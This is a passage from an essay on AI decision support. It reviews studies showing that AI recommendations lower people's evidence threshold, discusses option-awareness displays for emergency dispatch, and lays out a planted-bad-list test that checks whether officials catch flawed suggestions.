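In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some people had no help, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, with or without further information, and some saw only evidence. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but recommendations changed how much evidence people needed before they answered yes.

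To see how this can happen, suppose two analysts each examine 100 files that match a suspect and 100 that don't. One finds 80 of the matches and wrongly accuses 20 people. The other finds 85 matches and wrongly accuses 25. Both are right in 160 cases out of 200, but the second requires less evidence. Benk and Miller measured this with two formulas from signal detection theory:

*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

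*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

*H* is the share of real matches that a person finds, *F* is the share of non-matches she accepts, and Z converts each share to a position on the standard bell curve. A higher *d′* means she is better at telling matches from non-matches, and a lower *c* means she needs less evidence to accept a match. The two analysts have almost the same *d′*, but *c* is 0 for the first and −0.18 for the second.

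Recommendations alone lowered *c* by 0.19 compared with no help, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. People who saw only evidence had a *c* that was 0.09 lower. That difference could be chance, but evidence may still lower the threshold, since 0.09 is about half the effect of recommendations alone. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their knowledge didn't prevent the drop in their threshold. The evidence-only group took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people with only a recommendation.

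Those extra seconds are a serious drawback in an emergency. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for decisions about resuscitating trauma patients. Information and a recommendation led to better decisions than no AI. Information alone didn't significantly improve decisions, but it also didn't differ significantly from the combination. A program can also give information first and a recommendation later. In *Beyond Recommendations*, pilots who had continuous support decided faster when they also got recommendations, though the recommendations could disrupt their reasoning.

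Miller proposes evaluative AI for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. He warns that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and he accepts that his approach doesn't help people work out what matters to those affected. The approach does give the doctor control over which of the seven diagnoses to examine. If her patient has a disease that isn't on the list, the evidence may at least make her doubt all seven.

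### Seeing how an option could turn out

Evaluative AI fits questions with a right answer, such as what disease a patient has. People choosing an action also need to know how it might turn out. A list that gives one expected result for each option hides the range of possible results. Jill Drury, Gary Klein, Mark Pfaff and others have developed displays that show this range, and they call the understanding people get from them *option awareness*.

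Drury, Klein and colleagues, in *Requirements for Data Mining the Decision Space*, describe how such a display works for a dispatcher who must decide how many fire engines to send to an explosion:

1. A simulation runs each option many times, varying what the dispatcher doesn't know or can't control, such as the size of the explosion and the traffic.
2. The program gives each run a cost, which includes damage, casualties, the expense of sending the engines and the risk of not having them for the next emergency.
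3. The display shows the spread of costs for each option as a box plot, with lines marking the best, worst and middle results.

The dispatcher can then look for a *robust* option, one with acceptable results under the widest range of plausible conditions, which may not be the option with the best expected result. Suppose the care home's program simulates each plan 100 times and the river floods in 30 of the runs. The bridge plan fails in those 30 runs and takes 40 minutes in the other 70, while the hill road takes between 55 and 65 minutes in every run. A list sorted by the most likely time would put the bridge first, but the display would show the manager that the bridge plan failed in 30 runs.

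She could also use it to improve an option. *Sympathetic Decisions* (Drury, Klein and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of three options with the same average cost. The first has both the lowest best-case cost and the highest worst-case cost. A cautious person might reject it, but it may become the best of the three if she can see what causes the worst case and prevent it. The earlier paper used data mining to find such causes. In one set of simulated fires, sending two or fewer engines always ended badly, and a small fire always ended well if more than three engines came from station B in under seven minutes.

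The clearest published numbers come from an experiment by Pfaff and colleagues. According to Medical Xpress' *Emergency response could be faster, better, and more confident with 'option awareness'* (2013), people read 40 simulated emergencies and chose how many vehicles to send. Those who saw only a description of the emergency chose the correct number 42 per cent of the time, and usually sent too few. Those who also saw the likely outcomes of sending each number of vehicles chose correctly 67 per cent of the time. They took about as long to decide and were much more confident.

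This is a large improvement, but if the same model produced both the display and the correct answers, the result mainly shows that people could read the display. A dispatcher would have been just as confident if the model had left out something important. Drury and colleagues later gave two displays to working emergency responders in a week-long exercise. One showed several ways to borrow fire engines from neighbouring areas. In their example, four ways of borrowing 11 engines had the same arrival times, but some left the lending areas much worse prepared for their own fires. They reported only qualitative results from the exercise.

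These displays need a good simulation and a set of options to run through it. They can also hide value judgements in the cost assigned to each run. Drury and colleagues suggest, for example, using insurance tables to put a value on lives lost. As an alternative, they suggest plotting lives and property separately, which would leave the dispatcher to weigh one against the other.

### A test with planted cases

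Any of these designs might work in a laboratory but fail in an office. An organisation can check its own system by planting bad lists among the ordinary ones and counting how often people catch them. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real luggage.

1. Experts who haven't seen the program's lists study a set of past cases and agree on good answers. Each file must contain enough information for a careful person to reach one.
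2. The testers remove the best option from some lists and fill others with options that the experts consider unacceptable. They mix these with a larger number of ordinary lists.
3. People who normally use the system work through the cases at their usual speed, with their usual interruptions. The testers stop any decision from taking effect.
4. The testers count how often people notice that something is wrong, refuse the list, and find an answer that the experts consider better than anything on it.
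5. Another group with similar experience works through the same cases without a list.
6. The testers repeat the exercise with more time and new participants.

Noticing an omission is the hardest to count, because someone can spot one and say nothing. The testers could ask people to talk through their decisions as they work, or interview them at the end.

Suppose the council plants 40 bad lists among 160 ordinary ones. Its officials notice a problem in 14 of the 40, refuse 10 and repair 6, or 15 per cent of the bad lists. Failures at each stage need a different remedy. In 26 cases nobody noticed a problem, so the screen may need to show what the program excluded. In four cases an official noticed a problem but picked from the list anyway, perhaps because refusing was too much trouble. In another four an official refused the list but found nothing better, so the council should improve what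 happens after a refusal.

The group without a list shows how much of this is the program's doing:

| | 40 planted cases | 160 ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers with the list | 6 | 140 |
| Good answers without a list | 18 | 100 |

In the planted cases, officials working alone found three times as many good answers as those using the list, so the list was probably keeping people from answers they could have reached. If officials working alone had also found only six, the cases would just have been hard. But the list helped a great deal when it was sound. On these figures, it would raise the total number of good answers unless more than about 45 per cent of real lists were bad. The council might still find the losses in the first column unacceptable if they left people trapped upstairs.

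Officials might repair more of the 40 if they had more time. If an extra ten minutes raised the number from six to 20, the council would need to give them fewer cases before redesigning the screen. If the number stayed at six, lack of time would not be the main problem.

The ordinary cases also show whether people refuse the lists they should. Suppose the officials refuse 10 of the 40 bad lists and 4 of the 160 good ones. After the council enlarges the "none of these" button, they refuse 20 of the bad lists and 32 of the good ones. They catch twice as many bad lists, but mostly because the button has made them more willing to refuse any list. Their ability to tell good lists from bad has fallen, from about 1.3 to 0.8 on *d′*, the measure Benk and Miller use.

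A low refusal rate does not by itself show whether people are checking a program's suggestions. The Polish employment clerks rarely changed the category their program chose. Planting cases with known errors could have shown whether the program was usually right or the clerks were approving almost everything.

With only six repairs out of 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 29 per cent, even if the cases are independent. People who know about the test may also be more alert than usual. Because the testers chose how many bad lists to plant, the result doesn't show how many the program produces by itself. To estimate that, experts would have to examine a random sample of its real lists.

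For decisions with no agreed best answer, the testers need another standard. They could show the care home's manager all eight plans, ask which she prefers, and some weeks later give her a list without that plan. If she picks another plan and doesn't look for the missing one, she may have forgotten it or changed her mind, so they would have to ask her which. The testers also can only remove options that their experts have thought of. If the experts all assume that an evacuation needs vehicles, the test won't reveal that the program can't suggest staying indoors.
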